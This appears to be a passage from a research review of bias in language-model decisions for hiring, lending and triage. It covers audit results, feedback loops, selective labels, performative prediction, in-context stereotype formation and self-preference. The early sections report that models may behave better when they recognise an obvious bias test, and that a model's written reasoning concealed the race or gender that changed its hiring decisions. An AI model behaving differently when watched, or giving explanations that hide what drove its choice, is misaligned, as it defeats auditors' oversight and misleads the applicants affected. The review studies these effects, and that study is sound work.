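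This kind of reversal may not extend to other decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for a published reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the published one in hiring, but their ranking estimates for lending and triage were too imprecise to do so.

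When the appeals in the money task were identical except for the names, most models split the $10,000 equally nearly every time. The average gap between white and other names was $36, and the average gender gap was $25. Lukk then disguised the test by giving the claimants different stories and balancing the names across them. The average gap rose to $121 for race and $102 for gender.

One possible explanation is that the models recognise an obvious bias test and behave better in it. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models almost always recognised transparent audits. But the models they tested also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, which suggests that an equal split may be the normal response when nothing relevant differs. Noise could also explain part of the increase. Lukk's average counts a gap in either direction as positive, so more random variation in the answers would raise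 it even if no group were at a disadvantage.

Morla and colleagues made a mistake of this sort in an early draft of AgentFairBench. They gave each profile six versions of a name, covering men and women from three racial groups, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. The gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical prompt, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. For scores that follow a bell curve, the ratio is 2.25, so almost all of the apparent disparity came from comparing the range of six scores with the difference between two.

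Using a corrected method, Morla and colleagues tested four models on 7,909 decisions and found a consistent effect in four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, and in each, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. They found no consistent effect in lending or triage, but they used only twelve profiles for each, so they could easily have missed a small bias.

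### Prompts that resemble real use

Researchers have found much larger gaps with more realistic prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used plain prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and the gap in interview rates almost disappeared. They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

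Adding details about Meta to the prompt widened the gap in favour of Black candidates from 2 to 11 points for the open model Mistral Small, even though the prompt still told it not to discriminate. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason before answering removed these gaps, but the instruction to be selective brought them back. Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

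The praise for diversity on Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase. Removing names from the résumés would not have removed the bias either. On anonymous résumés, the models favoured candidates in the alumni network of a historically Black college over those in the network of a mostly white one.

The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning. A recruiter reading it would have found only ordinary-sounding comments about qualifications.

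Realistic detail doesn't always produce bias. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would include. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four models on 210 résumés with descriptions of 14 jobs and found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames that signal caste. But the wording of an advertisement can matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job seekers and rated their interest in a job. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, the models gave their lowest ratings when playing Black applicants.

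A clean audit is therefore good evidence only about the model, prompt and task it covered. If an employer later adds a paragraph about company culture to the prompt, the audit no longer covers the system in use.

### When one model summarises for another

In some hiring systems, one model summarises each application and a person or a second model judges the summary. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, again changing only the name. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job.

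The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little, but occasionally a lot. In one summary for a chief executive's post, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same applicant had a Black man's name, the sentence listed "staff management" as experience, something the applicant had done rather than could do.

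Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score each applicant's fit for the job out of 10. When the models read the résumés directly, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, these differences nearly disappeared, but individual results became less stable. With a pass mark of 6, the share of name swaps that changed whether an applicant passed rose from 5.6% to 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.9% to 10.2% for Gemma.

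No group consistently lost from this, so an audit that compares group averages would have passed the system. The effect is closer to chance than to bias in the strict sense. The name was also often not the cause. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name markedly changed the fourth sentence, running the same name again also changed it markedly.

When the second model received the full summary, the share of changed results fell to 4.4% for both models. This was lower than when GPT-4o-mini read the résumé itself but higher than when Gemma did. The factual sentences evidently made the scores more consistent, though a badly worded final sentence could still raise or lower them.

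### Old prejudices, overcorrections and new biases

A feedback loop in a language model's decisions can entrench whatever bias the model starts with, which may be an old prejudice, an overcorrection or something new.

Language models still reproduce racial stereotypes in some tasks. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) had 19 models label short biographies that differed only in a name, and found that the labels reflected these stereotypes. A model that seems fair when it accepts or rejects applicants may therefore be less fair when it labels their files for someone else to use.

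The models in FairFund-Bench also reproduced a common moral judgement about who deserves help. They gave people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, $469 more than people whose own choice had caused it. The latter got $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as heavy drinking. Drinkers who had started treatment got $795 more than those who had not. These gaps are several times larger than any that Lukk found for race or gender, and they appeared consistently across models and tasks. Many donors would agree with the ranking, but a welfare agency may be legally required to ignore the cause of someone's need. Unless the agency put that rule in the prompt, the model could apply the common moral judgement in its decisions.

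The gaps that Karvonen and Marks found are in the opposite direction to historical discrimination, but they are still biases because the candidates in each comparison were equally qualified. In the graduate scheme, where each year's recruits become examples in the prompt, a model with these biases could strengthen a preference that the company's earlier recruiters never had.

Other biases are unrelated to social prejudice. Roy and colleagues found that when a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected which one it picked. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. If an employer's software listed applicants alphabetically, people called Adams could be favoured over people called Young year after year. An organisation that checked only for discrimination against groups that past employers had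 disadvantaged would miss this bias.

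## How can a decision system's own output preserve its bias?

An audit tests a model at one moment, but once an organisation acts on the model's answers, those answers determine which results the organisation can learn from later. This feedback loop can preserve a bias and sometimes increase it. The theory covers any rule that people update from experience, including a recruiter's hunches, so little of it is particular to language models. Most of it consists of mathematical models and simulations, which show what a feedback loop can do under stated assumptions, but not how often real systems behave that way.

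### Missing evidence about rejected people

Suppose an employer hires from a group only if it estimates that at least 60% of the group's members succeed in the job. Group B, for example people with career breaks, has a true success rate of 70%, but the employer has hired only ten people from B and five of them succeeded. It therefore estimates B's success rate at 50% and stops hiring from the group. Without new hires it gets no new results, so its estimate will still be 50% in ten years.

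Bad luck alone can start this. Among groups with a true success rate of 70%, about 15% would have five or fewer of their first ten hires succeed.

Group C, by contrast, has a true success rate of only 50%, but seven of its first ten hires succeeded, so the employer overrates it and keeps hiring from it. About half of the next ten hires succeed, which brings the record to roughly 12 out of 20, or 60%, and a few more hires take it below the cut-off. The employer was wrong about both groups, but only its mistake about C led to further hires, whose results corrected it. Wrongful exclusion therefore lasts longer than wrongful inclusion. Wrongful exclusions also accumulate, since a run of bad results can push a good group below the cut-off at any time, and nothing then brings it back.

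A decision system's output can preserve its bias because of a gap in the data known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as its example. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can learn whether he would have reoffended if released, which is what a risk score has to predict.

The gap also makes tests of a replacement unreliable. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system the organisation wants to improve. If the employer tested a language model on its old records, those records would include only the original ten people from B.

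Two obvious fixes don't work. The employer could check whether it treats groups fairly among the people it hired. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this the naive approach because it ignores everyone else. The employer could also fill in the missing results with the model's own predictions, but this can amplify a bias. In B's case, the model would predict that half of the rejected applicants would succeed. Adding 100 such predictions to the records would make the mistaken 50% look well supported.

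Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on accepted cases can lead to the worst of the available models. In their example, every applicant would have a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. Nine in ten applicants are of a common type and the rest are of a rare type. The model has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours the rare type. If the lender knew how everybody would behave, retraining would set this number to zero, and the lender would accept all applicants. But a lender that starts with even a slight preference for the rare type lends only to them. Every loan it makes is repaid, so retraining pushes the preference to its maximum, and the lender continues to reject the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

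The example is deliberately extreme, because the model has no way to favour the common type. It still shows that excellent results among accepted people are no evidence that the rejections were right.

As a partial remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues also propose training on a pessimistic estimate of the missing outcomes, within limits set by the results of similar people whom the lender accepted. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants in each of 400 rounds, this came closer to the full-information model than retraining on accepted cases did. But the method requires the lender to know how sharply repayment rates can change between slightly different applicants, and a lender with a strict cut-off can't establish that from its accepted cases alone.

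### The urn model of police patrols

A cut-off stops the system from collecting any more evidence about group B. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) used a model of police patrols to show that a system can also preserve a bias while it continues to collect data on everyone.

In a simple model, a police officer decides which of two districts, A or B, to visit each day by drawing a ball at random from an urn. The urn contains a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. She puts the ball back and visits the matching district. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour. She is therefore more likely to visit the district with more recorded crimes, and each visit can add to that district's record.

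Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because the police used to watch A more closely. The officer visits A on 60% of days, so on average 60% of the crimes she discovers are there. After the next discovery, the expected share of red balls is (60 + 0.6) / 101, which is still 60%. The expected split stays at 60/40 however long the process runs, although the correct split is 50/50.

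Chance will move the split around before it settles. Its final value follows a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the two starting numbers. A longer history makes the final split more predictable but not more correct. With 60 and 40 records, A's final share will usually be between about 50% and 69%, while with 6 and 4 it could easily be anything from 30% to 86%.

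If patrols are assigned in proportion to recorded crime, a small difference in crime rates can grow into a large difference in patrols. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. In proportion to actual crime, B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the records start out even, B supplies 52.4% of the next discoveries, so its share of the records rises. But once B has 52.4% of the records, it gets 52.4% of the visits and supplies 54.8% of the discoveries. Its share keeps rising past the correct value, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

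The drift can be very slow. On average, B's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold for B's share of the total to rise from half to two thirds. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the system replaces old records with newer, more lopsided ones.

Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. The two districts with the most records had 609 and 379, and each record had a 1% chance of dropping out each day. Based on estimates of drug use, the district with 609 records should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the patrols converged on it alone.

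Residents' crime reports make a large difference because they can arrive whether or not an officer is there. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula for the Oakland example gives the busier district a final share of about 60%, which is still above the correct 56.7% but much closer to it than to 100%. The calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, but real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

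Analysts can also correct the records directly by giving less weight to crimes that were more likely to be observed. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, the officer visits A on 900 days and B on 100, and one visit in ten uncovers a crime. She records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the probability of a visit to that district removes the false difference, giving 100 for both (90 / 0.9 and 10 / 0.1). Statisticians have used this method since the 1950s for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Ensign and colleagues use a variant that randomly discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each district. In their simulations, the corrected patrols settled around the right shares.

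The correction works only if every district has some chance of a visit. It fails in the hiring example because group B has no chance of acceptance, so there are no records to weight.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

In the examples so far, decisions affect only what the organisation finds out. Its hiring decisions don't change group B's 70% success rate. A decision can also change the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay.

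This example illustrates the size of the effect, using numbers invented to fit a simple model from the same paper. Half of a bank's customers have short credit histories and half have long ones. If the bank charged everyone the same, 70% of the short-history customers and 30% of the long-history ones would miss a payment. Instead, the bank charges each group according to the share it expects to miss a payment. For each percentage point that a group's forecast is above 50%, higher charges raise the group's actual rate by 0.2 points. For each point below 50%, lower charges reduce it by the same amount.

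The bank first forecasts that 70% of short-history customers will miss a payment. This is 20 points above 50%, so the charges add 4 points, and 74% of the group miss a payment. The bank retrains its model on these results and forecasts 74%, which raises the actual rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at 75%. By the same arithmetic, both settle at 25% for long-history customers. The bank's forecasts are then exactly right, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50.

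Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. A model θ is stable when no other model has a lower average error on D(θ), the data that result from using θ. Retraining a stable model on D(θ) therefore produces the same model. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the research that followed, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data never give a reason to change the model.

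Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The smoothness β limits how strongly a shift in the data can alter the slope of the error, which training follows. The convexity γ measures how sharply the error rises as a model moves away from the best one. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 under this condition, so the distance shrinks towards zero. In the bank example, the factor is 0.2, and the forecast starts 5 points away from 75%, then is 1 point away, then 0.2.

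If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a traffic service that predicts a clear road can attract enough drivers to jam it. If it then predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road clears, so the forecasts can alternate indefinitely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if the error function lacks the required smoothness or convexity. A neural network's error is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that repeatedly retraining a language model will converge.

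### Why an accurate model can be a poor choice

A stable model is known to outperform the alternatives only on data that it helped to produce, so convergence can be mistaken for success. Perdomo and colleagues therefore separate stability from optimality. An optimal model has the lowest average error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would create. If predictions barely affect outcomes and the error function is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together. With stronger effects they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest error.

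The "optimal" model minimises the forecaster's error, not harm to customers. In the bank example, it forecasts that 83% of short-history customers will miss a payment, but only 77% do. Its average squared error is still slightly smaller than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because its higher charges make the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the data as they are, from steering, or pushing people towards behaviour that suits the model. A bank that cared only about predictive error would have a reason to steer short-history customers into more financial trouble.

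In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who benefited most no longer receive it. They die sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between the two groups. The model therefore scores better after it has begun to cause harm, on the usual measure of how well it separates patients who survive from those who don't.

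Retraining a model on the results of its own predictions could make its bias worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%. If the machine improved enough in the meantime to save some such patients, the hospital's data would not show it.

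Both cases are thought experiments based on realistic medical assumptions. They show that a hospital has to judge such a system by comparing what happens to patients with and without it, not by its accuracy after launch.

### Discrimination that makes itself true

People can also react to a decision system before it has judged them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, analysed an economy in which two groups of workers start out identical. Workers decide whether to pay for training that qualifies them for a better job. Employers can't directly observe who is qualified, so they rely on an imperfect test. They set a separate pass mark for each group, and the mark is higher when they expect fewer of the group's workers to be qualified.

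Suppose the better job is worth £10,000 to a worker. In the group that employers trust, 90% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people pass the employers' test. Training raises a worker's chance of the job by 60 percentage points, which is worth £6,000, so everyone who can train for less than that does. Employers set a higher pass mark for the group they doubt, and only 40% of its qualified people and 10% of its unqualified people pass. Training raises their chance by only 30 points, which is worth £3,000. Workers in this group whose training would cost between £3,000 and £6,000 don't train, and the resulting shortage of qualified people confirms the employers' doubts.

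This is harder to correct than the employer's false belief about group B, which a few more hires from B would probably have exposed. In Coate and Loury's equilibrium the belief is true, because it has changed the workers' behaviour, so even complete and accurate data on every worker would confirm the employer's low opinion.

Coate and Loury found that requiring employers to give both groups the better job at the same rate eliminates the stereotype under some plausible conditions, but that under equally plausible ones the stereotype persists or gets worse. The rule can backfire if employers comply by lowering the pass mark for the group they doubt. If 98% of that group's qualified members and 85% of its unqualified members pass, training is worth only £1,300, and even fewer people will pay for it.

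*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to rules that a machine learns from data. In its model, a person invests in a qualification if w × (TPR − FPR) > C, where w is the value of being accepted, C is the cost of qualifying, and TPR and FPR are the shares of qualified and unqualified people in the person's group whom the system accepts. With a perfect assessment, TPR − FPR is 1 for every group, and the only equilibrium in which anybody invests is the best one for all groups. Subsidising the cost of qualifying helps the disadvantaged group even when the assessment is imperfect.

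The formula suggests a weakness in audits that compare only acceptance rates. A system can accept 50% of each of two groups while selecting by skill in one and almost at random in the other. Members of the second group then have little reason to acquire the skill. The model in the freelance-marketplace audit had a similar pattern, though nobody has shown that it discouraged any freelancers from acquiring skills.

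### Where each loop enters

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and sorts the feedback loops they describe by the part of the system that a decision affects.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Unrepresentative data |
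| Individual | People's real qualities | Workers who expect rejection don't train | Real inequality left by past unfairness |
| Feature | The information on file | A repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score | Misleading measurements |
| Model | The data for retraining | An employer learns only about the people it hired | Unrepresentative data |
| Outcome | The result to be predicted | A high interest rate makes default likelier | Misleading measurements |

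Group B and the police patrols are model loops, the bank's charges create an outcome loop, and Coate and Loury's workers form an individual loop. In a sampling loop, a group can disappear without any new rejections. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users, about half of them from a group less interested in its content. Users who received no recommendation left, and the larger a group's share of the platform, the more likely replacements were to come from it. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89.

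Several feedback loops can operate at once, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. A single lending decision can affect the borrower's finances, her credit score, her chance of repaying, the lender's training data and her willingness to apply again. Even if the lender perfectly corrected its records for selective labels, people who had stopped applying would still be missing from them.

A language model with fixed weights could also be part of a model loop if past decisions reach it through its prompt instead of through retraining. Researchers have tested this possibility.

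### When a loop weakens a bias

Feedback can also remove a bias. This is most likely when the system keeps receiving results for the people it misjudges, those results are accurate, and its decisions don't push people towards the outcome it predicted. All three conditions held for Group C, so the employer soon learned that it had overrated the group.

In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform began by underestimating one group's interest in a video by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeatedly updated users' profiles with accurate information about what they clicked on, and the error eventually fell to about zero. Without this feature loop, the platform would have kept underestimating the group's interest.

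Random error can help too. When the simulated platform learned only about users to whom it had recommended the video, its forecasts quickly became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other. The poor forecasts eventually improved because noise in the data occasionally put someone from the less interested group above the cut-off, and the platform then learned about that group. Inconsistent marking by a language model might similarly let through a few people who would otherwise be wrongly excluded, although an organisation could do this more reliably by deliberately accepting some applicants at random.

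A prediction can also turn out wrong because it prompts people to prevent the harm it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the fall never happens, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. But if the hospital retrained the model without accounting for the treatment, it could learn to rate such patients as low-risk and stop issuing the warnings that protected them.

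The correction fails when the results themselves are biased. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models a company whose recruits join its hiring committee and favour people like themselves. In one version, a group's apparent performance equals its true performance multiplied by its share of past hires. If a group with a true performance of 0.4 makes up 70% of past hires and a group with 0.6 makes up the other 30%, the weaker group appears to score 0.28 and the stronger one 0.18. In simulations, standard learning algorithms often settled on the weaker group, even though they deliberately try out both options. Under these conditions, hiring more people from an overrated group makes it look even better, so the employer would never discover its mistake about group C.

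## Can a language model entrench a bias without being retrained?

A language model with fixed weights can still adapt to earlier cases and results in its prompt, an ability called in-context learning. It tends to continue any pattern they contain. These cases may come from the conversation so far, or from a memory file that software saves and inserts into later prompts. In the graduate scheme, they come from past recruits' files.

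The people a model evaluates can adapt as well, for instance by rewriting their applications in a style it rates more highly. Either kind of adaptation can create a feedback loop even if nobody retrains the model. So far the evidence comes almost entirely from experiments and simulations.

### A hiring game with four identical groups

In 2022 the psychologists Bai, Fiske and Griffiths argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form false beliefs about a group without any initial prejudice. One rewarding experience may be enough if it discourages them from trying equally good alternatives. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues used a game from this line of research to test whether language models do the same.

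The model plays a consultant who fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and the model is told nothing else about them. It picks one applicant, gets immediate feedback on whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point for each success. The jobs fall into four classes according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both, lawyers only on competence, childcare aides only on warmth, and janitors on neither. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

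Wu and colleagues use a stratification index to measure how far a player sorts groups into different kinds of work. For each group, they calculate the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the group's hires that went to each job class. The entropy is 2 if the hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so it runs from 0 (no sorting) to 2 (every group confined to one class). A group with 76% of its hires in one class and the rest spread evenly over the other three would score about 0.82, and one with 90% about 1.37.

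Each model played 30 games with each type of prompt. The human scores come from 200 people who played the same version for an earlier study, *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
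| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly among four classes. People sorted the groups far more than chance would, and the leading models sorted them even more than people did.

The pattern usually changed from game to game. Tufas might become doctors in one and janitors in the next, which suggests that the models were reacting to early results and not to the sound of the names. Wu and colleagues also gave each model 400 single vacancies with no history, and the index fell to between 0.03 and 0.23. Chance alone would give about 0.02 for 400 hires spread evenly over the groups, so a few models may have started with a slight leaning. Wu and colleagues take the results as proof that the models had no initial associations, but they compare them with 0.25, the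 score for random assignment of 40 hires. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, and even its index was nearly eight times larger once it could see its own past decisions.

Newer and larger models sorted more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored over eight times as high as its 2024 predecessor, Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes in single answers, did worse in the game. Stronger models likely sort more because they detect which choices have worked and repeat them, rather than choosing more or less at random as weaker models do.

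Wu and colleagues then replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, and the jobs with ones stereotypically associated with those groups. GPT-4o still scored 1.52, but this time its assignments barely changed between games. The model was mostly reproducing old stereotypes, so it had little opportunity to form new ones.

Every choice has the same 90% chance of earning a point, so a model scored only on points loses nothing by sorting the groups and has no reason to explore. The sorting harms the applicants, whose group now determines their work. In a variant where the groups did differ, each succeeded 90% of the time in one job class and 85%, 80% or 75% in the others. After 40 hires, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of hires didn't help. However, even if spread evenly,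 40 hires allow only 2.5 tries for each of the 16 combinations of group and job class, too few to reliably tell 90% from 85%.

Real recruitment differs from the game in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effect. Employers wait months to learn how a recruit performs and never learn how the people they rejected would have performed (the selective-labels problem), so a record of past hires would grow more slowly and stay one-sided. Employers also know much more about each applicant than the name of their group.

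### What reduced the sorting

Extra information about applicants did help. Wu and colleagues ran a version in which the model resettles refugees from four ethnic groups in Canadian cities. Adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The models could apparently use the relevant details as another way to explain successes and failures. A full CV might also help, although Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.7 with age and education included.

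Asking the models to reason before answering usually made only a small difference. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also had only a small effect. Three of the four models tested at a higher temperature showed no significant change.

Lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10% had a larger effect, because frequent failures led the models to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 when it reasoned first. The effect was smaller with more realistic odds. When applicants' chances ranged from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o, which had sorted least at 10%, scored 0.82 answering directly and 0.60 with reasoning.

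Telling models to be fair, or that the city valued diversity, worked for some models but not others. Rewarding exploration worked most reliably. The prompt offered a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points, where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa hired in a class earned a full extra point, the second half a point and the third a third. With this bonus, every model except Gemini sorted less than random assignment would, and less than people did when offered the same bonus.

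The bonus succeeds partly because it rewards the even spread that the index measures. When Wu and colleagues secretly made each group suited to one class of work, the bonus lowered the share of successful hires. An employer who doesn't know whether a difference between groups is real can't tell in advance whether such a bonus would lead to better or worse hiring decisions.

### Locking onto one of two equal options

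*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) used a game without the hiring game's jobs and groups, or the associations they carry. Each model played a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, with the results of earlier trips listed in the prompt. Each planet yielded gold on 25% of visits. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model each played 200 runs of 100 trips at each of four randomness settings.

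Under the strictest setting, DeepSeek chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its runs, compared with 95% of runs for Gemini and 90% for GPT-4.1. People doing a similar task split their choices 49% to 51% on average.

The human average alone doesn't prove much, because DeepSeek's choices also averaged 50/50 under one setting, with about half of its runs locked onto X and half onto Y. But DeepSeek's individual runs strayed much further from the average, typically by 45 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50, compared with 18 for people. An auditor who pooled the decisions of many such systems would see a balanced total, even if nearly every system had its own strong bias.

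Wang and colleagues then fitted a simple learning model to the choices. Each planet has a value V, which starts at 0 and changes by A × (r − V) after a visit with result r. The learning rate A sets how far one result moves V. The fitted rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets were equal. Suppose A is 0.15, finding gold counts as 1, and finding none counts as 0. If the first visit to X succeeds, X's value rises to 0.15, and three failures in a row lower it only to 0.09. Further failures bring it closer to 0 but never to it, so X stays ahead of Y, which is still unvisited and has a value of 0.

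The effect of a small lead depends on how consistently the player acts on it. In the fitted model, the probability of choosing X is 1/(1 + e^(−τ(V_X − V_Y))), where a higher τ makes the choice more deterministic. Wang and colleagues capped τ at 5, and the estimates were almost exactly that. Even at 5, the explorer would choose X only 78% of the time if X had a lead of 0.25. The language models were more rigid, switching planets after just 3% to 9% of failures under the strictest setting, so the cap probably understates how deterministic they were. More randomness made them switch somewhat more often but seldom changed the overall pattern.

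As in the hiring game, sticking with one option didn't reduce the models' rewards when the options were equally good. The models also did well when planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, choosing X on at least 95% of trips under the strictest setting. But X was also the planet they nearly always tried first, so the experiment can't show how often they would have missed a better option listed second.

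### Newer models and lessons from bad luck

Developers have since replaced all three of those models. Tests of newer models suggest that poor exploration is now less common but hasn't disappeared. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that the names of the options bias which ones a model explores, and that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, explored too little.

Many AI agents keep a memory by writing themselves a "lesson" after each task and reading it before the next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such lessons turn chance results into lasting rules. It used 256 invented situations, such as sending invoices, in which either of two tools could do the job. Records of past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson. A fresh session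 of the same model then saw the full records, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

Across eleven models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson from the failure, compared with 0.4% when the saved note was irrelevant. In both cases, the session had the same records and knew about the same failure, so the difference came from the model's own note. The effect was much weaker when the records stated that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had developed a fault.

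The bad luck affected later choices by six models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and three Claude 5.5 models, any effect was below 10 percentage points. Lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. The employer's mistakes about groups B and C were similarly asymmetric.

Changing the instruction for writing lessons also reduced the wrong choices. They fell to 7.5% when the model was told to judge a decision only by what was known beforehand, and to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that allowed it to say that nothing needed to change.

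Nakayashiki tested tools rather than people, and each lesson affected only one later choice. A hiring system could similarly write a note such as "candidates with career breaks have struggled here" after one recruit left early. If the system then stopped hiring such candidates, there would be no new hires to contradict the note. No experiment has yet followed a current model through that whole cycle.

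### When applicants write for the model

Applicants can sustain a bias even if the model has no memory. Many now write their applications with a language model, and employers increasingly use one to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had each model write a new opening summary. The model then chose between its summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

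After adjustment for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it would pick its own about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The three models that Xu and colleagues compared with human raters tended to choose their own summary even when the raters preferred the human-written original.

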